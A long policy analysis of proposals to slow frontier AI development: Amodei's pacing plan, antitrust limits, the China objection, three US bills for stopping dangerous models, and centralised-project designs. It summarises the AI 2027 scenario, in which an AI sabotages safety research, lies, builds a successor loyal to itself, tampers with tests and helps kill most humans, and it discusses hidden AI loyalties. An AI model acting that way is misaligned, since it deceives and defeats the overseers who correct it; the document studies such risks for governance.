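Some features of the November outline fit poorly with a plan to protect incumbents. An established company that wanted protection would usually ask for a single set of national rules and a shield against lawsuits. Amodei, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. Yet investors did not seem to expect the plan to hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. That is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons and a 14-day wait costs little.

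### Which companies would slow down

Whether Amodei's plan would preserve the current ranking of AI companies depends on which companies it binds. In August Amodei said that Anthropic's preferred version would restrain the best models but not those catching up, and so would hurt the frontier companies and help their challengers. In September he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are compatible if he meant that the leaders would keep their positions relative to one another while losing ground to everyone else. Only that loss of ground would reassure people worried about a closed group of three or four companies.

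Whether the waiting period slows only the leading company depends on its wording. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a company that only matched the best existing model would not have to wait. The proposed law would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that means greater than any existing model, only the front runner waits. If it means greater than the same company's previous model, every frontier company waits and their order stays the same.

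Even on the first reading, followers would gain slowly. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and both companies work at twice the ordinary pace, so that the gap equals eight months of ordinary progress. Suppose also that researchers who have to use the previous model work at 1.5 times the ordinary pace. With each new model, the leader then gives up

lost progress = wait × (2 − 1.5).

A three-month wait sets the leader back one and a half months of ordinary progress per model. A follower that starts eight months of progress behind and never has to wait would catch up after five or six models. If the leader's wait were 14 days, catching up would take about 35 models. If both companies had to wait, the gap would not change.

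Capability thresholds could have a larger effect. As under any ceiling, other companies could narrow the gap while the leader was held at a threshold. But the first company to show that its safety and security were good enough could then move ahead alone. The company with the largest safety staff might well be first, and Anthropic would be a strong candidate.

| Measure | Who is slowed | Likely effect on the order of companies |
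|---|---|---|
| Tests, audits and evaluators | Companies at or near the frontier | Leaders can afford them more easily than a company that has just arrived |
| Waiting period for models that advance the frontier | Mainly the front runner | Followers gain slowly |
| Waiting period for every frontier company | All of them | No change |
| Capability thresholds | Whoever reaches one | Followers catch up, until one company passes |
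| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Rivals gain very slightly |

The proposal would limit how fast a few leading companies can advance and set caps that each company can lift by meeting a safety standard. This would leave more room for challengers than a freeze on the whole industry. How much more depends on definitions that Congress or an agency would have to write, and the leading companies have the strongest reasons to lobby over them.

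Leicht gives a different reason why pacing could spread power. If progress outruns everyone's ability to respond, he expects a frightened government to take blunt measures, such as closing a company or deciding who may build and use AI at all. Slowing AI modestly now might avoid a much greater concentration of authority later.

### Agreements between competitors

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on restricting what they produce, because such agreements tend to raise prices and reduce choice. A joint slowdown looks much like such an agreement. The early paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to stop when a model turns out to be dangerous. They could each stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree to stop together, or all accept one auditor's verdict, or the law could require them to stop. The paper names antitrust law as a particular obstacle. The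 obstacle should be greatest for the two versions in which companies make promises to one another.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. In Lawfare in June 2026, Felstead described a coordinated pause as the most acute form of this problem. Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A market leader was publicly offering to stop work on its most lucrative products if its competitors did too.

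In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao consider the large AI companies' call for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) they propose a structure for safety talks instead. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to "form a cartel".

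Felstead also argued in Lawfare that policymakers could give safety cooperation clearer protection. A narrow protection seems less likely to concentrate power than a general exemption. Companies can share information about a dangerous behaviour without being allowed to agree on how fast each of them may advance. A broad exemption could let a few executives privately set the pace for the whole industry, without the involvement of smaller companies or customers. Pachocki's idea that each company should adopt limits individually reduces the legal problem but may not remove it, because a court could still treat matching public promises as an agreement.

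A law avoids most of this, because companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring. It also moves the decision from the companies to elected representatives and the officials they appoint. Several bills before Congress would create such a regulator. The September plan relied on companies to coordinate, with government support. The November outline is better in this respect, as long as the agency stays independent of both the companies and the president.

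### Ceding a lead to China

President Trump and others object that slowing American companies would give power to China. Amodei shares much of this fear. In June he compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models warned that authoritarian states could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people far more deeply. A slowdown that put such a government in the lead could concentrate power more than anything an American company is likely to do.

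The strength of the objection depends on the size of the lead. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90 day wait would cause a delay of two months, which is between a sixth and a third of that lead. He estimates that his later milestone, the automation of nearly all office work, would slip by three and a half to five months, which is between 29% of a twelve-month lead and 83% of a six-month one. The United States would probably keep its lead under the waiting period Amodei first proposes, but it would lose that lead if an agency kept lengthening the wait while Chinese developers continued at full speed.

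Amodei replies that the government can slow China by other means. He wants tighter export controls on chips and the machines that make them, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Leicht also thinks the lead is large enough that Congress and the president may soon be willing to restrain AI progress, with or without a deal with China.

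Lifland draws a different conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the United States can gain by using up its lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a verified international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, he would restart development and go as slowly as possible without losing to China. His plan gives institutions far more time, but the opening pause uses up the lead before anyone knows whether China will agree.

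The two aims of Amodei's plan also conflict. He wants challengers to be able to catch up with the leading companies, but he does not want China to catch up with the United States, and some of the strongest challengers are Chinese. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, which approached the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost, prompted the industry's July letter. Export controls would let Amodei slow the leaders without helping such companies, but they would also remove some of the competition that he says his rules would encourage.

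Outside the United States, the effect on power would depend on who still had access to chips. In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and the coalition would admit any country that met its standards, which include a ban on AI-powered repression. These standards could protect people in member states from their own governments. A country outside the coalition would face a group that controlled the supply of chips and set the terms of entry, and slowing the leading companies would not change that.

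## Three US bills that would let the government stop a model

Amodei's outline left the definitions and the choice of regulator to Congress. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals that would settle both, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

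These powers would put a check on the heads of AI companies. They would also give the president, who appoints the Secretary of Commerce, a new way to pressure every leading AI company.

### The approval system that already exists

The US government already influences which models companies release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration had not published the framework behind its reviews by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework. In early December, a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers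 until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

Congress is therefore choosing between a power set out in law and one that the executive already exercises under unpublished rules. A law with clear criteria and a right of appeal could leave the president with less discretion than in 2026. But it would have to replace the informal system, because officials who could use either one would choose whichever constrained them less.

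### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan introduced the first version in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists further sponsors from both parties. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. The revision would not override stronger state laws. Other terms of the July version may also change.

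Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains how the July version would let the government stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

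- giving help that is not otherwise publicly available with a cyberweapon or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

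The company could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal from there. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for a single violation lasting the full 90 days, and wilful violations would be crimes.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, would handle day-to-day oversight. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for providing so little for this office. The Under Secretary would license private verification organisations, and each of the largest developers (roughly five, according to the post *Congress moves at tech pace*) would have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it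 to the Secretary.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Under this bill, a company would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could keep a model off the market without first finding that there was an emergency. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER.

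The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

SAFE is the only one of the three that directly limits the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what they put into development. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would keep human witnesses inside the companies, which helps guard against secret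 loyalties.

The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and are still asking experts for comments. The sponsors promise strong government oversight with due process, and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs says the proposal would set a minimum, and states could add stronger protections.

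| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce |
| On what grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | The model lacks approval | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger in an emergency |
| For how long | 45 days, then 90, renewable (July version) | Until the regulator approves it | Depends on the final text |
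| Who tests | Private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The Secretary could issue emergency orders under SAFE almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If AI progress has doubled in pace, as METR estimated, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the earlier rate. The delay also affects who holds power, because the Secretary could halt a model during that time without the detailed safety standards that would later make it easier to tell a justified order from an arbitrary one.

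### Regulators that do not build

Carlsmith's point that a regulator can say "stop" and "go" without owning the technology applies to drugs as well as aircraft. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market but cannot sell it. An official who abuses this kind of power can ruin a company, but that does not give the official what the company makes.

All three bills take this approach. None would merge the companies into a state project, so the companies would remain separate from the regulator and from one another. A president who wanted an AI system with a secret loyalty would still need help from people at a company.

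The comparison with aircraft and drugs is imperfect because examining a drug gives an inspector little power, while someone with access to a frontier model can use it to plan, persuade or hack. This difference matters most for SAFE, whose evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone else used them. FRONTIER's private verifiers would get unredacted records and assessments, which reveal a lot about a model but wouldn't let the verifiers use it.

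But a regulator that never works closely with frontier models may have to rely on developers' claims about what those models can do. The aviation regulator similarly relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. SAFE's evaluators would be better able to contradict a company, as long as the law limited what they and their superiors could do with their access.

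### How a president could misuse the powers

Oversight that makes it harder for a company's leaders to seize power could help a president do so. A president could approve loyal companies' models quickly and make other companies wait, or exempt projects run for the government. Officials could also demand privileged access as a condition of approval, such as a version without safeguards for an intelligence agency. A company that needs permission for every release would find this hard to refuse. The president might then get the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, without the government building its own model.

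Leicht expects a frightened government to take blunt measures. The defence and intelligence agencies are well placed to take them, because they can act quickly and keep their reasons secret. They are also important customers of the AI companies, and in early 2026 the Department of Defense used this to pressure Anthropic.

The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

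Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while that case continued. Within a month, therefore, the courts had given Anthropic some of the protection it asked for.

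The dispute supports both sides of the argument about enforcement. Officials punished a company for refusing military and surveillance uses, the kind of abuse that critics of a strong regulator expect. But they did it without a licensing law, through the government's purchasing powers. Rejecting all three bills would leave those powers in place, and passing them without limiting those powers would give officials another way to apply pressure.

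### A hypothetical test

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally dangerous models. Alder's executives support the president's political rivals, while Birch's chief executive is a close ally of the president. The president wants to stop Alder's model and exempt Birch's.

**Under FRONTIER,** the president would first need the Secretary of Commerce to act against Alder. The president could dismiss a Secretary who refused, though the Senate would have to confirm a permanent replacement. The Secretary would have to claim that Alder's model posed an imminent danger of mass casualties or enormous damage. Alder could demand evidence at a hearing and go to court, where the fact that Birch had a similar model would help Alder's case.

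Alder might lose a lot of ground to Birch even if it wins its appeal. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days. If the orders stopped development as well as release, and Birch kept working at twice the ordinary pace, Birch would make nine months of ordinary progress in that time. The leading American companies are so close together that this could put Birch well ahead. The right of appeal protects Alder only if a court acts within days or weeks.

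Exempting Birch would be much easier, because the Secretary could do nothing. Birch's verifier would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary would only have to consider an order. Judges also generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Supreme Court held this in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case brought by prisoners sentenced to death who wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used for lethal injections.

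State attorneys general could make this favouritism harder. Under the July version, those who opted in would receive incident reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day if a company broke its transparency or verification duties. An attorney general from the other party could sue Birch when the federal government would not, though only the Secretary could halt its model.

**Under MONITOR,** the president could hurt Alder by delaying approval. Officials could ask for another test, then question the result, without ever formally refusing. A good report from an independent verifier would make the delay harder to defend. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, also lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions and order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. But lawsuits take time, and Alder could not sell its model while it waited.

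The First Amendment's protection of free speech might help Alder too. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt court ruling. Similar rules in MONITOR would make it much harder to block a company by leaving its application unanswered.

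Birch would need approval as well, so officials could not exempt it by doing nothing. To favour Birch, they would have to approve a model they knew to be dangerous, and journalists and Congress could compare the record of that decision with how officials treated Alder. That makes favouritism more visible than under FRONTIER. But the approval requirement applies to release, so Birch might still use an unapproved model internally.

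**Under SAFE,** the president could ask for an emergency order against Alder, or press CAISI to set stricter limits on the company's growth. Pressing CAISI would be less conspicuous. If the law let CAISI set different limits for each company, officials could hold Alder to a slow rate and call it a technical judgement. Requiring the same limits for all companies with similar capabilities would prevent the crudest version of this.

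SAFE would make it hardest to exempt Birch. Government evaluators would work inside the company and would know if its model failed the tests. The president could order them to keep quiet, but more people would then know about the favouritism, and one might tell Congress or a journalist. People harmed by Birch's model could also sue the company without the regulator's permission.

Stronger state laws would restrain Birch under all three bills, because California could hold it to rules that the federal government had chosen not to enforce. They would not help Alder, because California could not lift a federal order against it. Congress would need to limit the federal power to protect Alder.

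### Safeguards the bills contain or lack

**Judicial review.** Of the three bills, FRONTIER's July version describes its appeal process most fully, and it puts the burden of proof on the government. SAFE's sponsors have promised due process, which would protect companies most if the final text set a deadline for the court's decision. The most useful addition to MONITOR would be a deadline for the regulator, after which a company could go straight to court. Granting a licence automatically after the deadline would protect companies better, but it could allow a dangerous model to be released because the agency was short of staff.

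**Reports to Congress.** Under FRONTIER's July version, Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power. A refusal to act would produce no order, so Congress might never learn that a verifier had warned about Birch. Sending every referral to the relevant committees, in secret if necessary, would inform Congress of such warnings. The July version also requires an annual report on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry. That report need not cover their independence from the White House, though the Under Secretary would control their licences.

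FRONTIER's orders expire, so the Secretary must justify each extension. A sunset clause would similarly make Congress vote to keep the law itself, but the July summary doesn't include one. With a sunset clause, however, a company that wanted to escape regulation could lobby to let the law lapse just as AI was becoming more dangerous.

**Appointment and removal.** All three bills place the regulator in a department whose head the president can dismiss at will. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Under Secretary would not need Senate confirmation. A commission whose members serve overlapping terms would be harder to capture quickly, but legal protections against removing them may not hold. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed their removal only for specific causes.

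**Other federal powers.** FRONTIER's July version would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out secret orders on those grounds. It would not stop an official from restricting a model by giving a different reason, such as foreign access, the subject of the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. It also would not prevent another dispute like the one over Anthropic's military contracts.

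The July version of FRONTIER excludes "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Some exclusion makes sense, because a military system may be designed to cause damage. But the government's lawyers would usually be the first to decide what is lawful, and the most dangerous system in a coup could be one that the armed forces had already bought. A model that obeyed the president over the law might therefore never trigger an emergency order. Congress could cover this case by having evaluators independent of the president test military and intelligence models for such loyalty and report the results to committee members of both parties.

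## The slowdown in AI 2027 and its single national project

A merger of AI companies is central to the best-known story about slowing AI, though none of the three bills would bring one about. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells how a fictional American company builds superintelligence. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". In the slowdown ending, the president merges the leading American AI projects into one.

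*AI 2027* describes a scenario that five people found plausible after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 others. It is not evidence that anything in the scenario will happen. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for such AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that by July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

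### The branch point

In the story, a company called OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has 10% and is two months behind, partly because China stole one of OpenBrain's earlier models. In July 2027, other American companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain, but it already has the president's support.

By September, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, makes the company's algorithmic progress about fifty times faster. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. The White House fears both the AI and OpenBrain's growing power. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest. Instead, it expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee jointly manages the project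 and must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, Agent-4 stays in use and designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. This successor wins the trust of nearly everyone in government. It makes a sham peace deal with China's AI, which is just as misaligned, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. The authors thought this ending was the more likely one, according to AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview with co-author Eli Lifland.

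### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4.

OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of this caution. In November the president responds by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively closes the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has 50% of the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent. The heads of the five companies agree in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features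 for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow something like this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The slowdown gave White House officials a reason to use the merger plan they had already drawn up in August in case China threatened America's lead.

The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, perhaps by giving the AI a secret loyalty. The committee adopts several checks against this. All members must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. The AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later systems. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI. Safer-1's readable reasoning also helps,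 because it makes a secret loyalty harder to hide.

These rules protect committee members from one another, but they protect the public only when the members disagree. The members disagree about the 2028 presidential election, and since nobody can secretly ask the AI for campaign advice, they give both major parties equal access to it. The opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI. The vice president, who is also running, replies that Congress would be far too slow to keep up with AI, and voters mostly accept this, even though rapid AI progress makes outside checks more necessary.

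The slowdown delays OpenBrain's superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028, while the committee's control of the merged project lasts for years. By 2030, AI systems have helped protesters topple the Chinese government, and countries are joining a federal world government under obvious American control. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* considers a similar outcome. It argues that the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) could become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion is large enough.

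### Who rules afterwards

The slowdown ending leaves open what the committee does with its power. Its members control the AI but mostly leave elections alone, and AI 2027 argues that this can't last. The public would eventually demand that democratic institutions take over, and the committee would then have to give up its power or use the AI to subvert democracy.

AI 2027 considers it plausible either that the committee would keep its power or that power would spread more widely. Members who want power widely shared could alert Congress or the press. Congress could do little against AI systems that all opposed it, but it would have real influence if the committee were split. Power might then spread from the committee to Congress and eventually to the public. But some members might be ambitious, or afraid that a more open government would uncover their past crimes. The AI could also offer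 them an almost certain way to keep power while appearing democratic. According to AI 2027, the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, before outsiders noticed.

Democracy's survival would therefore depend on the character of ten to twenty people and on their failure to agree. *AI 2027* attributes its happier ending partly to luck and to "virtuous people winning power struggles". It prefers slowing down to racing but does not recommend the rest of this path. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown, which would not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Kokotajlo has since told Rodriguez and Cox that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be "terrible", and his team now recommends a different slowdown, Plan A.

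### Why slowing down can lead to a merger

If domestic AI developers merge, they can pause to make their AI safer without losing ground to one another. Merging also pools their compute, which can lengthen their lead over foreign rivals. If pooling turned a two-month lead into an eight-month one, the merged project could pause for six months and still be two months ahead.

In *AI 2027*, a regulator could have ended the race among American companies without closing anyone's project by ordering them all to slow down together. But this would not have given OpenBrain five times the compute of China's DeepCent, which was what the president wanted. The merger therefore has more to do with China than with competition among American companies.

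Merging into a single project also gives the people who decide when to stop a reason to continue. Unlike a regulator, members of the Oversight Committee get to use a dangerous model if they approve it, so voting to continue gets them a stronger tool sooner.

### Approving the next step without sharing secrets

Carlsmith thinks the pressure towards a single project is stronger between countries, because rival states have no neutral inspector whom they all trust with their secrets. The lack of such an inspector matters more for approving further development than for stopping it. Inspectors can confirm that a rival has stopped by checking that its chips are switched off, without learning what ran on them. But to get approval to continue, a developer has to show that its next system will be safe, and the evidence may reveal how it builds its systems.

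An inspector who leaked that evidence could shorten the slowdown by helping any covert project running on hidden chips. Suppose such a project has a tenth of the leader's compute. If the compute needed to reach a given level halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith uses, the project needs about 27 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. A leaked method that cuts the necessary compute to a quarter would save two halvings, or 16 months, so the project would get there in about 11 months.

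The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes an example of this distrust. In June 2028, American diplomats warn China that its AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then supply tests for the Chinese to run themselves. The model passes, but it has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests ran, so it may have tampered with the tests. A country can protect its secrets by running tests on its own computers, but it can rely on the results only if it can trust those computers.

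Carlsmith considers several ways out:

- **Sharing everything.** If countries pooled their methods, inspectors would have no secrets to leak. But the leader would give up its advantage in algorithms, and would be worse off if cooperation later broke down. A full version of this is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries run together.
- **Approving nothing.** A ban with no route to approval avoids the problem. Carlsmith doubts that countries could sustain one for decades, and he wants researchers to use the time to study how to make real AI systems safe.
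- **One country in charge.** A dominant state could impose the rules on others and approve only its own projects. It would need no shared inspectors, but it would need overwhelming military power, perhaps based on AI.
- **Better inspection.** AI might check safety evidence without revealing the methods behind it, or countries might find inspectors they all trust. Carlsmith hopes for something like this but has no worked-out design.

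Until better inspection methods work, governments that want to slow AI development and later resume it can only choose between pooling and dominance. Under either one, whoever controls the strongest AI also has the power to stop it. Carlsmith is particularly worried about dominance, even by a democratic country.

A national project could be a step towards dominance. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted to race, but a government could use the same programme to slow down once it was far enough ahead.

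### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the fullest comparison. It concludes that centralising is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams within the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain racing between separate companies. Competing companies also have reasons to expose one another's unsafe systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

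The merger could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling compute might speed up American development and so create room for a later pause. But bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might respond by merging its own companies, perhaps more efficiently. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

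Model theft matters for a slowdown because it can wipe out the lead that a cautious developer hoped to use for safety work. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend, and more money and government help to do it. It would also be a more tempting target, and rivals might attack it sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies, by providing the protection itself or requiring it. On this view, security is a reason for government involvement, but not necessarily for a merger.

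**Internal checks.** Having several projects instead of one has a clearer advantage for internal checks. Rival developers can audit one another's AI, and competition gives them a motive to expose a secret loyalty in a rival's system. They also have to sell good systems to keep their customers, which gives the public access to stronger AI, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself. A single project would probably also be closer to the White House, since a president with limited time can work more closely with one project than with five. The project and the government would then be less able to check each other.

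The weight these checks deserve depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for more time. But that makes sense only if a merger gains time, which Forethought doubts because it expects China to speed up in response. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that many developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

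Some people think a merger is inevitable, because training costs keep rising or because the first company to automate its research will leave the others behind. Forethought disagrees. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, for example, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government could also limit the leader's advantage by making it sell competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.)

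### Dividing control of a central project

Supporters of a central project can reply that its founders could divide control of it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or give a system wider permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Internal auditors would examine how the project handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Staff who disagreed could have someone else argue their case anonymously. The project would also prepare for an attempt by its own members to seize power.

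Forethought suggests limiting the project to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. The project would then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Only one organisation would advance capabilities, so it could slow down without losing to a domestic rival, and the public would still have a choice of suppliers.

The most detailed plan for dividing control is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which is modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation for satellite communications. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later. Members would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. This temporary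 monopoly would let the project slow down during an intelligence explosion, and slowing down for even a few months at a time might be very valuable.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, the other founders 15% between them, and the remaining countries up to 33%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its loyalties, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every other founder voted with it, the United States would have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision.

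That margin could disappear. The plan lets large companies buy part of the 23% set aside for later members, but without voting rights. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. It would then need the other founders only to meet the rule that two-thirds of them must agree. The draft treaty also doesn't list starting a new training run as a major decision, so the United States could apparently order one by itself, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

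Votes matter only while the country that holds the computers respects them. Forethought raises this objection to its own proposals for a single Western project, where checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". It asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. The Intelsat plan includes physical safeguards against this. Half the compute would be outside the United States. The project would encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that no country could use a stolen part on its own. Leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that shuts down the data centres.

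The switch would separate the power to stop the AI from the power to use it, which the committee in *AI 2027* never did. But any one of nine governments, or a spy who gained control of one government's switch, could halt the whole project. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this and mentions a milder version, in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. If the founders owned the chips on their own territory, the United States would keep half the compute whatever the others did.

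All these designs need preparation. In *AI 2027*, the White House sets up its committee through a contract with OpenBrain, in the middle of a crisis and without terms from Congress. A board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would need legislation, and the Intelsat plan would need a treaty among nine governments. Forethought is now less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because it thinks a muted intelligence explosion is more likely than it did before. It still sees value in working out the details early, in case political opinion changes suddenly and leaders rush to create such a project.

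## A worldwide ban on superintelligence and the authority to enforce it

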